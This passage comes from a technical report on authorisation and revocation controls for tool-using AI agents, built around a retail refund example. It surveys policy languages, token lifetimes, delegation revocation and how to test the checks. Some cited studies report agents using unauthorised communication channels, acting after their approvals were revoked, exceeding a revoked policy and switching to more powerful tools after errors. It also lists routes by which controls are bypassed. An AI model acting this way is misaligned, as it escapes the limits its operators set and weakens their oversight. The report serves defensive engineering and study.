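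| Agent registry | Proceed if the agent was active in the last five minutes | Stop |
| Deployment evidence | Proceed if this copy passed its check in the last ten minutes | Stop |
| Task grant | Stop, because nothing shows which record the case needs | Stop |
| Judge or approver | Proceed if written rules settle the request | Stop if the request needs a referral |
| Central log | Proceed while the gateway can store the entries itself | Stop |

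The times are examples. The retailer should choose its own by considering what a retired agent could do in five minutes, since an attacker might take the registry offline to keep such an agent working. A known suspension must stay in force throughout the outage, no matter how old the record is.

If the agent is stopped, an employee can still issue the refund by hand through the ordinary refund screen, with their own rights and limits. This is a better emergency procedure than a switch that turns off the agent's checks, because someone will eventually forget to turn the checks back on.

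### Where to enforce the verdict

| Place | What it can observe | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The full tool call, the task and what the agent has already read | Connections opened by programs the agent runs; everything, if someone tampers with the harness |
| Tool gateway | Calls and arguments from every harness that uses it | Tools built into the harness, direct connections, and a tool server's later actions |
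| Network | Destinations of all connections routed through it, including those from programs the agent starts | Usually the order number and amount, because the traffic is encrypted; activity within one machine |
| Resource | The actual operation and the current data, whichever route the request took | The task's purpose, unless the request includes it; later use of the data |

According to the evaluator METR, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorized channel in July 2026. A check on tool calls has no effect on communication that bypasses it. The retailer therefore has to list every route from the agent to money or data, then close the routes that have no check.

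The payment service should accept agents' refund requests only through the gateway. Otherwise an agent with a valid token could bypass the gateway by connecting to the service directly. Network rules can also block direct connections, but they can't replace the gateway, because a permitted connection looks much the same whether the refund is for 60 euros or 6,000.

Silverlock wants the harness and the network to fail independently, so that if a request exploits a bug in one, the other still checks it. They share the same policy and task state, however, so an error there can affect both. He therefore requires the shared part to refuse requests when it fails.

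Other systems enforce limits below the level of tool calls. Zhou and Zhang describe AgentBound, which confines the processes of tool servers, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. These can cover actions that never appear as tool calls, such as an agent clicking a refund button on a web page. But it is difficult to translate "refund order 4471" into the web requests the page will send, and the translation may need updating whenever the page changes.

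### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Many of the tools behind such a gateway will use MCP, whose current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits at that time.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. If a tool server communicates over the web and supports authorisation, it should follow the specification's OAuth rules. The client sends an access token with every request, and the server must verify that the token was issued for it. It must not accept or pass on any other token. This prevents a tool server from forwarding the employee's token to the payment service, for example. The revision also discourages open self-registration, which earlier produced many anonymous clients, and keeps it only for compatibility.

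These rules do not cover programs that run on the same machine and communicate through standard input and output. Those programs take their credentials from their environment, so the tool server may never receive a token that identifies the employee or the task.

Even over the web, the specification uses scopes. If the token lacks a scope, the server should name the missing one, and a client acting for a user should then request a new token. To avoid losing access, the client requests the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate during a run, the opposite of what a task grant is meant to achieve. Silverlock's solution is never to let such a request exceed the task's original limits. The retailer has to enforce this at its authorization server because the protocol doesn't include task grants.

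A tool server may choose which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments, so it could require a special scope for refunds above 200 euros. But the protocol doesn't define that rule or compare order 4471 with case 881, so the tool server, the gateway or the harness has to.

### Writing the policy

The retailer also needs a language for its rules. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses "permit" and "forbid" statements. A request passes if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. The refund rule might be:

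```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.agent_status == "active" &&
  context.deployment_approved &&
  resource == context.grant.order &&
  context.amount_cents <= context.grant.remaining_cents
};
```

In Cedar, making active status a condition of the permit is safer than forbidding all requests from agents that aren't active, though the prohibition would be more natural. Cedar skips a policy that causes an error, so if the agent's status is missing, it skips the prohibition and another rule may still permit the request. When the permit depends on the status, a missing status leads to refusal. Checking policies and requests against a schema catches many such errors.

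Small mistakes are easy to make even in short policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a tool limited to refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy tests for an amount below 500, so it would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, is more general. It can search and combine arbitrary structured data, so the policy can look up the registry entry and the grant itself:

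```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action.name == "issue_refund"
  data.registry[input.context.agent].status == "active"
  data.deployments[input.context.session].approved
  grant := data.grants[input.context.case]
  input.resource.id == grant.order
  input.action.properties.amount_cents <= grant.remaining_cents
}
```

Without the line that sets "allow" to false, a request that meets no rule produces no result, and a carelessly written gateway might not treat that as a refusal. Large policies are harder to analyse in Rego than in Cedar because Rego is more flexible. Cedar's designers left out features such as loops so that tools could prove properties of a policy.

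OpenFGA stores relationships instead. The retailer records that employee 27 handles case 881 and that case 881 concerns order 4471. A general rule lets whoever handles a case refund its order, and OpenFGA follows the links to check whether employee 27 may refund order 4471. This suits a company with millions of documents and constantly changing teams, because moving an employee to another case requires changing only one relationship, not the policy. Limits on refund amounts fit this model less naturally, although OpenFGA can attach conditions to a relationship.

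Cedar seems the best choice for the refund agent, because the agent's rules are few, concern money and need careful review. OpenFGA would suit a general office assistant better, possibly with another language for limits on amounts and times. None of the three keeps a running total of what an agent has spent, so the payment service still has to do that.

### AWS's AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a Cedar-based decision service for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how a gateway intercepts calls between agents and tools and evaluates each one before allowing it. The policies are outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent. Staff can write a rule in ordinary language, and the product converts it to Cedar. Someone should still test the converted rule at its limits, as the $500 example illustrates.

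The product denies by default, and any active prohibition overrides every permit. A customer can set a whole gateway to record verdicts without enforcing them. AWS explains that a customer can also do this for a single policy. The retailer could run a stricter refund rule this way for a week and count the legitimate refunds it would have blocked. The danger is that a gateway left in this mode logs denials but lets every call through.

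AWS's example policy identifies the user and limits the amount, but its "resource" is the entire gateway. To restrict a refund to order 4471, the policy would have to compare the order number in the tool's arguments with the right one from a trusted source. The product checks only traffic that passes through its gateways, so customers have to block other routes themselves.

### What the log must hold

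An investigator should be able to reconstruct the refund from the log without asking the agent anything. An entry might contain:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-02T09:40:12Z",
  "task": "case-881",
  "template": "refund-case-v6",
  "person": "employee-27",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "session": "s-20417",
  "enforced_by": "payments-gateway",
  "operation": "create",
  "requested": "refund 60 EUR on order 4471",
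  "request_hash": "9f2c...",
  "evaluation_id": "eval-20931",
  "checks": {
    "registry": "active",
    "deployment": "version 14, match",
    "grant": "permitted",
    "judge": "allowed"
  },
  "verdict": "allow",
  "outcome": "accepted, payment due 18:00"
}
```

The verdict and the outcome need separate fields because an allowed request can still fail. The gateway should log the request and the verdict before it forwards the request, and add the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log contains a request with an unknown outcome, which someone can check against the payment service's records. For reads, Silverlock also records how much data came back, if the resource reports it. That figure can reveal a permitted query that deserves attention because it returned 10,000 records instead of one.

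The model's account can't replace these entries, because a planted instruction can distort it and the model may be wrong about what happened after a call timed out. The account may still help an investigator find out why the model made the request, so the retailer can keep it and label it as the model's statement.

The log has gaps in the same places as enforcement. For example, a network log may show that the agent contacted an outside server but not what it sent. Silverlock wants organisations to state these gaps explicitly, because an investigator may otherwise take a lack of entries as proof that nothing happened. He also advises against storing every prompt and response, because they contain personal data and most investigations don't need them.

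### Cryptographic evidence of authorisation

A log entry is only as trustworthy as the system that wrote it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) tested whether an agent could instead prove that a request satisfied a policy, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that its spending limit covers a refund without disclosing the limit.

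In their prototype, the proof shows that the agent holds the secret behind its identifier, that the proof belongs to one particular plan, and that the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy. A gateway verifies each proof and rejects any that are reused or fall outside the permitted time.

On a desktop computer, producing a proof took about 0.41 seconds and checking it took 0.31, averaged over 20 runs. At that speed, producing and checking proofs for 200 requests would take nearly two and a half minutes. These times include starting a new program for each step, so a better-engineered version should be faster, but the tested policy was very small and a larger one might take longer. Using one proof for a whole plan would save time but make checks less frequent.

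The prototype doesn't bind the proof to the circumstances of the request or to an explicit policy version. The policy is built into the proof system, so changing a rule means rebuilding part of that system. The proof also can't reveal a badly written policy. If the retailer had set the limit at 6,000 euros by mistake, the agent could produce a valid proof for a refund of that size.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise that proving a request was authorised doesn't prove that the system executed that request. A harness could obtain a proof for a 60-euro refund and then send 600 euros. Closing this gap requires evidence from where the operation happens, such as attested hardware or a signed receipt. For the refund, the payment service could sign the hash of the request it carried out, and the retailer could compare it with the hash in the gateway's log.

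## Keeping decisions fast and up to date

A permission decision is only as current as the records it relies on. If an agent makes 200 requests, the decision point can look up every record again for each one, which keeps its answers current but slows the run. Reusing earlier answers is faster, but it may let through requests from an agent that its sponsor disabled a minute ago.

### The exposure window

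The exposure window is the time from a change in an agent's status until the last enforcement point acts on it. Suppose the sponsor disables the refund agent at 9:20:00, and the change takes two seconds to reach the copy of the registry that the decision point reads. The decision point caches each registry answer for 30 seconds, and the payment gateway caches each verdict for 10 seconds. In the worst case, the decision point reads the old status just before the change arrives, and the gateway fetches a verdict based on that status just before the decision point discards it. The three delays then add up, and the gateway lets the agent through until 9:20:42.

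The retailer's delivery service accepts any unexpired token without querying the decision point, and the agent's current token has five minutes left. The exposure window is therefore five minutes, and a faster payment gateway wouldn't shorten it. A company can find its own window by adding up the delays before a status change takes effect at each enforcement point and taking the largest total. The window starts only when the status changes, so it doesn't include the time someone needs to notice that an agent is misbehaving.

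An agent that makes five calls a second can do a lot in that time:

| What the enforcement point relies on | Window | Calls after the sponsor disables the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A one-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| A five-minute token | 300 seconds | 1,500 |
| A decision cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 150 |

These figures are worst cases, in which the agent gets its token, or the cache stores its answer, just before the sponsor acts. If the sponsor acts at a random moment, the average is about half the worst case. The figures are also for a single copy of an agent, so 50 copies behind a 30-second cache could make 7,500 calls.

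Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates exposure in the same way, as the call rate times the token's lifetime. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, add the time that news of the change takes to arrive:

```
calls after revocation = calls per second × (lifetime + delivery delay)
```

A delivery delay of ten seconds would raise the last row of the table from 150 calls to 200.

The harm depends on what the calls can do. If the payment service keeps a running total of refunds, even 18,000 calls can't refund more than 60 euros on order 4471. A research assistant with access to the whole customer database could copy 18,000 records in the same hour. Agents with broad permissions therefore need the shortest windows.

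### Expiry, introspection, status lists and events

Shortening the token's lifetime is the simplest remedy, because the receiving service only has to check whether the token has expired. The agent must renew its token more often, and the issuer can refuse if the agent's status has changed.

With introspection, the receiving service asks the issuer whether a token is still valid each time the token is used. The OAuth standard for introspection, RFC 7662 (Richer, 2015), defines a response with a true-or-false field called "active". This field describes only the token, so it can still be "true" for a retired agent if the issuer doesn't check the agent registry. Services may cache the responses, which reduces traffic but means they may accept a token for a while after it has been revoked.

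A status list lets a service check whether a token is still valid without asking the issuer about it. The issuer publishes a long, signed row of bits, and each token contains the position of its own bit. The service downloads the list and reads that bit. At one bit each, a million tokens need 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer also can't tell which agent a service is checking, which is useful when the service belongs to another company. A token that lasts five minutes gains almost nothing from a list that services refresh every five minutes, so this method suits longer-lived credentials, such as a certificate for an outside agent.

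The last method is to notify gateways when an agent's status changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. When the sponsor disables the refund agent, the retailer's identity system could send a "session revoked" event to every gateway. Each gateway should then discard its cached verdicts for that agent and refuse new requests. The framework leaves that response to the receiver, so the retailer has to program it. The event also has to identify the agent in a way the gateway recognises.

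The load depends on the method. Suppose 1,000 agents each make five calls a second with one token, and 20 enforcement points check them:

| Method | Worst window | Load | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Five minutes | About 3 new tokens a second | If the issuer is down, all agents stop within five minutes |
| Introspection on every call | A network round trip | 5,000 questions a second | If the issuer is down, every call stops at once |
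| Introspection with a 30-second cache | 30 seconds | About 33 questions a second | Calls stop as the cached answers expire |
| Status list, downloaded every minute | A minute, plus the publishing delay | One download every three seconds | A service may keep using an old list unless it enforces the list's expiry date |
| Pushed events | Usually seconds | Messages only when something changes | A lost event looks the same as no change |

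Pushed events work well with five-minute tokens because the events normally reduce the window to seconds, and if one goes missing, the token still expires within five minutes. Shared Signals also lets a receiver request a test event to check that the connection works. For a refund, the retailer should still look up the agent's status directly, because avoiding a wrong payment matters more than saving a few milliseconds.

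Some system also has to send an event for every relevant change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists several reasons for revocation: task completion, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory, a leaked credential and unusual call patterns. Different systems detect these, and an identity provider has information about only some of them. If the case system doesn't report that an employee closed case 881, the gateway will keep the grant until it expires.

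When a service answers from a stored record, it should state how old the record is. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents from different organisations, requires each verification result to include the source of the status, when it was observed and how fresh it is. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, sets a separate maximum age for each piece of evidence, based partly on the risk of the transaction.

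### Limiting the number of calls

Another option is a token that expires after a fixed number of calls. With a limit of 50, a disabled agent can make at most 50 more calls, however fast it works. An agent making five calls a second reaches the limit in ten seconds, and a run of 200 calls needs four tokens.

In Parakhin's simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step after its credential was revoked. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a token that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 when it checked for revocation every 23 steps, 500 when the system pushed a notice that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a token limited to 50 calls. These results follow directly from the simulation's settings and are not measurements of a real system.

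The ranking changed in a second scenario with ten slower agents, where tokens with a 60-call limit allowed 32.3 unauthorised calls on average, slightly more than the 29.9 under time-limited tokens. A slow agent takes a long time to use up its calls, so a token should have both limits and expire at whichever comes first. The receiving service has to count the calls, because a compromised agent could ignore its own count. Parakhin also points out that an attacker could use the remaining calls for whatever does the most damage.

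### Conditional Access in Microsoft Entra

In Entra, an administrator can use Conditional Access to block an agent outright or only when Entra rates it as high-risk. Microsoft states that Entra evaluates these policies whenever it issues or refreshes an access token. If an administrator blocks an agent at 9:20, a token issued at 9:05 can therefore keep working. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says such a block halts a compromised agent "immediately", but its procedure checks only token requests.

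Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) shortens this gap. Entra notifies a participating service about an important change, and the service then rejects the old token before it expires. This works only for some resources and events. Microsoft's documentation for agents doesn't give a token lifetime. According to its general documentation, ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, and a CAE event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An agent making five calls a second could therefore make up to 27,000 calls with an old token without CAE, and up to 4,500 with it. Settings and client software can change the token lifetime, so a company should compare the issue and expiry times in a real token from its own agents.

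CAE can also make tokens last longer, since Entra relies on events to end them early. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a set of proof-of-concept notes from March 2026, gives a token lifetime of 24 hours for software accounts that use CAE. If the events stopped arriving, an agent could make 432,000 calls in that time. The notes also describe a gateway that evaluates policy on each request and blocks a disabled agent within 30 to 60 seconds, when the gateway's cached answer expires. These figures come from an experiment and are not a product guarantee.

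An administrator can also write a policy that doesn't cover the agent's work. When the refund agent acts for employee 27, the employee is the token's subject, so Entra applies its policies for users and groups, not those aimed at the agent's identity. Some agents have their own user accounts, with a mailbox and chat access, and a policy aimed at a blueprint doesn't cover those accounts. An agent that uses an API key bypasses Conditional Access.

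An earlier version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* documentation listed blocking as the only control for agents acting under their own identity. The current version adds device and network requirements for agents' user accounts on managed machines, though part of this is still in preview.

### Changes between the check and the effect

Even if every lookup is live, a fact can change after the check but before the action takes effect. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the refund example the gap lasts from 9:40 to 18:00, but a fact can change even in a one-second gap.

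In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. They counted 56 with a possible gap, where the agent read something and later acted as if it hadn't changed. The count doesn't measure how often an attacker could exploit these gaps.

One of their defences, rewriting the user's prompt to discourage vulnerable plans, reduced the number of such plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. With all defences together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Combining two calls into one tool had a clearer effect. It cut the average gap between the calls from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, because the model no longer had to run between them.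 Conditions can still change within 0.08 seconds, so a payment needs a check inside the service that makes it.

Web pages create the same problem for agents that click and type. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a page's layout can shift so that the agent clicks the wrong button, or its data can change so that a purchase no longer fits the user's budget. A one-time code can also expire while the page looks the same. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers found this problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

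An approval can also go out of date before the agent's action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 published and fixed security flaws from three agent products in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. In five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the product carried out. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that the service should check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the agent's change permanent.

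In one experiment, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the fixed software, but someone had revoked the approval for 12 of the releases. A service that checked only whether the software had changed published all 12, while one that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. When such a refusal came without warning, the agents went on to publish to a separate test environment that they were allowed to use in 11 of 12 cases, so the refusal didn't end the task.

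The agents did not reliably do this check themselves. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro put the authorisation rule in the prompt and gave some agents a tool that could reveal a change. Without a notice, all five models mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

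The service also has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves the coffee machine refund in case 912 on the basis of one photo. The customer then sends a second photo, and another manager approves the refund on the basis of that photo but withdraws the approval a minute later. If the service checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether any approval matches the current photo, both checks pass. But the refund has no valid approval, because the first approval concerns the old photo and the second is no longer live.

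If approvals and payments belong to different services, the approval service can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact refund. The payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. For order 4471, the payment service should request the reservation shortly before 18:00, because one issued at 9:40 would bring back most of the original gap between approval and payment.

Shajari's authority epochs address a related problem by making approvals fail after the agent's general authority changes.

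### Names that lead to a different object

The meaning of a request can also change while its wording stays the same. The retailer may approve a refund to "the card on the customer's account" at 9:40, and a thief who has taken over the account may replace the card at noon. The system should identify the specific card before the decision and send the refund only to that card.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes how Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) prevents such switches for coding agents by checking the object itself instead of its name. The agent runs in a closed environment and must ask a separate program, the broker, for every file, command and network connection.

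Commey's first version let an agent reuse an approval to read a different file. The agent asked to read cert.txt, which was a link to a harmless test certificate. After a reviewer approved the request, the agent changed the link to point to a file of passwords. The text of the request was still the same, so the old approval still worked. Approvals now apply to the actual file behind the name, expire after ten minutes and can be used only once.

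ZTAC depends on full control of the files. A write takes two steps, which act as one only because the broker handles one request at a time and leaves no program running between requests. The developer's text editor could still change a file between the two steps. The retailer doesn't have this control over another company's payment service, so that service itself has to compare the card or order.

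The stricter design also prevents some useful work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The three failures had different causes: ZTAC doesn't let programs start other programs, it protects the files that set up a separate Python environment, and it doesn't support a common shortcut for saving changes to a project's history.

### Delegates that keep running

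When the retailer withdraws an agent's authority, other agents may still be working on its behalf. Suppose both the refund agent and a complaints agent use the delivery agent, and the refund agent also uses a photo agent:

```
employee 27 → refund agent     → delivery agent
employee 27 → refund agent     → photo agent
employee 31 → complaints agent → delivery agent
```

If employee 27 withdraws the delegation to the refund agent, the refund and photo agents should lose their authority. The delivery agent should keep its authority because employee 31 still authorises it through the complaints agent. A system that stops every agent below the refund agent would also interrupt the complaints work.

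VERA calculates who should lose access. G is the record of who has delegated to whom, and reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one unbroken chain connects to an original source of authority. When someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents to stop are:

```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

These are the agents that had a valid chain before the change and have none afterwards. This formula applies when one chain is enough to authorise an agent. If two managers must both authorise it, the company needs a different one.

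Liu and colleagues used recorded runs of agents built with the LangGraph framework to test 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another valid chain. VERA preserved the agent in all 320 cases, whereas stopping the whole branch always cut it off. In a comparison of 1,960 withdrawals, 880 of them affected agents in another organisation, and a method that looked only at one organisation's agents missed at least one affected agent in each of those 880 cases.

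When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effects need to be calculated together. If the retailer withdraws both delegations to the delivery agent but checks each one separately, it will conclude each time that the other delegation is enough to justify the agent's authority. In tests on random graphs, this mistake left at least one agent with too much authority in about 21% of cases.

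When notice of a withdrawal arrives, VERA checks a signed proof of the result. This check took 46 milliseconds with 200 agents and 464 milliseconds with 2,000. Individual tool calls then use the stored result. VERA doesn't deliver the notice, so a service that never receives it will keep accepting the photo agent. VERA also needs a complete record of delegations, which ordinary token exchange doesn't create.

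The delivery agent may also still have a job from case 881 in its queue. It keeps its authority for complaints, but that shouldn't let it finish the refund agent's job. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, require such work to stop unless the system explicitly moves it to another valid source of authority.

The procedure first prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under the withdrawn authority. Each service then installs a barrier against late actions and accounts for its queues, scheduled jobs and messages to other services. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service doesn't answer in time, the result is indeterminate, so a timeout never counts as proof that the work has stopped.

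In tests without outside services, late actions still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority. When barriers were added, the system refused them. An outside service that offers no way to query, block or expire its pending work can't take part in this procedure, so the retailer should avoid giving it long-running jobs.

### What the checks cost in time

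Suppose each request needs four lookups (the registry, the deployment record, the task grant and the order system), and each takes 5 milliseconds:

```
one after another:  200 calls × 4 × 5 ms = 4 seconds
all at once:        200 calls × 5 ms     = 1 second
```

The lookups can run in parallel after authentication because none depends on another's result. The system should reserve part of the refund limit only after all the lookups succeed. Otherwise, a request that fails could temporarily use up the 60 euros.

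When a permission request needs four lookups in parallel, it has to wait for the slowest one. If 1% of lookups take 100 milliseconds, about 4% of requests will include at least one of them. Over a run of 200 requests, that adds roughly three quarters of a second. The average response time is therefore a poor guide to how long a run will take.

*Securing the Agent* (2026) measured an extra 19 milliseconds for access checks on a search, compared with 3 to 7 seconds for a typical answer from a hosted model. Even at 3 seconds each, 200 answers would take about 10 minutes, and one check per answer would add less than 4 seconds. About 14 of the 19 milliseconds were spent reaching the authorization server, and less than one was spent evaluating the policy. A company that wants faster checks should usually move the authorization server closer to the system that calls it before looking for a faster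 policy language.

Policy engines can be very fast when their data are already in memory. In the Cedar team's own benchmarks (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. These benchmarks measure policy evaluation and leave out most of what slows a real request.

Reported times for systems built for agents differ widely because each paper timed something different. *aiAuthZ* (2026) timed a decision inside a gateway, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) timed a cloud service, and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) timed a search through every policy.

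| System | What the measurement covers | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | Policy evaluation and two database writes | 0.006–0.030 ms |
| Santos-Grueiro | The extra cost of checking authority at the moment of effect | 0.17–0.63 ms |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* | 1,000 policies, with the matching one last | 3.1 ms (median) |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* | 5,000 policies, with the matching one last | 17.2 ms (median) |
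| Commey | A signed request to ZTAC that does no other work | 4.0 ms (median) |
| *Before the Tool Call* | A cloud service, without the client's network delay | 53 ms (median) |
| *Before the Tool Call* | A local check that starts a Python program each time | 174 ms (median) |

The local check was slower than the cloud because of how the program started, not because of the policy. In ZTAC, finding the object and deciding took 0.012 milliseconds. Authentication took 3.6 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk before continuing, so that nobody can replay the request after a restart. The much lower figure in *aiAuthZ* presumably doesn't include waiting for a disk write.

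A system can run out of capacity even when each decision is quick. The 1,000 agents from the earlier example make 5,000 requests a second. At 5 milliseconds each, these requests keep 25 workers busy, and the retailer would need perhaps twice as many to handle peaks. One ZTAC broker handled 200 to 300 file reads a second, enough for 40 to 60 such agents. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* handled only 31 requests a second with 5,000 policies, because it read through them in order. Indexing the policies by action and resource would avoid most of that work.

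### How Zanzibar handles old data

Google's permission system shows that a central service can work at a much larger scale. *Zanzibar* (Pang and colleagues, 2019) reported that the system handled millions of authorisation requests a second, answered 95% of them in less than 10 milliseconds, and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Google achieved this partly by keeping copies of the permission data around the world and letting most checks use a nearby copy that may be slightly out of date.

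Using an old copy of the permissions can be dangerous. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then adds a confidential file. If the check for that file uses permissions from before the removal, Bob can read it. Zanzibar prevents this with a small marker called a zookie. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the file, and any later check on that version must use permissions at least as recent as the marker. Other checks can still use an older copy stored nearby.

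A retailer could do something similar. When the sponsor disables the refund agent, the registry gives the change a version number, such as 812. For refunds, the decision point then rejects any copy of the registry older than version 812. It must still receive the new version number, but one number is much easier to send to every gateway than the whole registry.

### What can be prepared in advance

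Some facts change rarely enough to work out before a request arrives, as Google does when its models classify documents and work assignments for Beyond Zero. Others have to come from the service that carries out the action:

| Fact | How the retailer can keep it |
|---|---|
| Which operations both the template and the agent's own approval allow | Calculate once, and again when either changes |
| Which employees belong to which team | Keep a ready-made list and update it when someone moves |
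| Whether the running copy matches its deployment record | Keep the result for the ten minutes of the task, unless an alarm arrives |
| Whether the agent is active | Keep for 30 seconds for harmless reads; look it up for refunds |
| How much of the 60 euros is left, and whether anyone has already refunded the order | Never reuse; check in the payment service as it pays |

The retailer can also store complete verdicts for requests that recur. *Faramesh* (2026) allows this only while the policy version and the relevant state stay the same. The retailer therefore has to store each verdict with the exact request and the version numbers of the policy, registry entry, deployment record and grant. If the registry entry changes from version 811 to 812, the next request no longer matches the stored verdict, and the decision point has to evaluate it again.

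This saves little time on refunds, because the remaining amount changes with each payment. It helps more with an agent that reads the same product catalogue hundreds of times in a run. The retailer could answer most of that agent's requests from memory and use the time saved to run live checks on the few that change something.

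## Testing whether the checks work

If the refund agent runs for a month without a bad payment, its checks may be working, or it may never have made a request that they should refuse. Testers therefore have to make bad requests on purpose. They also have to pair each one with a valid request that differs in only one fact, because otherwise a gateway that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

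*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 135 such pairs. In one, a memo tells the agent to e-mail a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's text is the same both times, but the label above it identifies the author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. A model passes only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second.

### A test for each check

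The retailer can run the same kind of test on its whole system, using invented orders and a payment service that moves no real money:

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Partner that should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired agent, live credential | Archives the registry entry but leaves the token and certificate valid, then requests order 4471's payment record | Refusal, with retirement as the reason | The same request from an active agent |
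| Unregistered copy | Starts the agent on a laptop, using its real name and a copied token | Refusal and an alert | A copy that the container system started |
| Altered prompt or tool list | Changes one word of the fixed prompt; in another run, adds an e-mail tool. The version stays at 14 | The copy doesn't start, or loses its access if it is already running | The approved settings in a different order |
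| Right request, wrong environment | Runs the approved copy on a machine with open internet access and requests a correct refund | Refusal, ideally before the model starts | The same request from the approved environment |
| Off-task request, valid credentials | Requests order 4472 while the agent is handling case 881 | Refusal, because the order is outside the grant | A request for order 4471 |
| Permission withdrawn mid-run | Has the agent read a record every second, then withdraws the grant at a recorded time | Reads stop within the exposure window, and the refund due at 18:00 doesn't go out | Reads for another case continue |
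| Unreachable decision point | Disconnects the gateway from the decision point and requests a refund | No refund; the harness gets an outage error and waits | The same request, once the connection is back |

The tester should confirm each result in the payment service's own records, because a gateway can log a refusal while the same request gets through by another route.

Tests of stolen access should give the attacker a working credential. *Optional Traps* (2026) gave the attacker a valid token in a small trial on Google Cloud, so the result depended on detection. Logging in to a decoy triggered an alert that revoked the attacker's access. The gateway refused the token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Each result was a single observation, so the trial showed that the mechanism worked but not how fast it usually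 is.

In the withdrawal test, the tester should withdraw permission many times, at random moments. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that checked for withdrawn permissions every five seconds. After a withdrawal, it took 2.6 seconds on average to start refusing requests, and 5.2 seconds at most. A tester who always withdrew permission just before the broker's next check would have measured almost no delay.

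Running the same case with and without protection shows whether the protection changed the outcome. Santos-Grueiro did this with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Across 23 runs, the protected version refused 28 unauthorized changes that the ordinary version had carried out.

A withdrawn permission can also remain in the agent's memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents act on a revoked policy that their memory system still returns, and whether a second agent repeats the action after reading the first one's journal. In one scenario, the policy allowed the agent to run any diagnostic command. The agent composed its own commands that went beyond this in 2 of 90 trials without a defence and in 4 of 90 with a guardrail on the tool. These numbers are too small to rank the defences, but they are a good reason to search the refund agent's notes after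 withdrawing a permission and to run its next case with those notes in place.

In the outage test, the agent's next action matters as much as the gateway's response. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents several tools that could each do the job, then simulated connection errors in the less powerful ones. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool first in only 5 of 544 scenarios. In 13 more scenarios, it switched to a more powerful tool after trying one of the less powerful ones, and in another 35 it switched after trying two. If the refund agent can also reach a general database tool, a short outage might lead it to use that tool instead.

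### What to measure

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring false denials, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of the audit trail, as well as attacks prevented. For the refund agent, six measures cover most of what a buyer or auditor needs:

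| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
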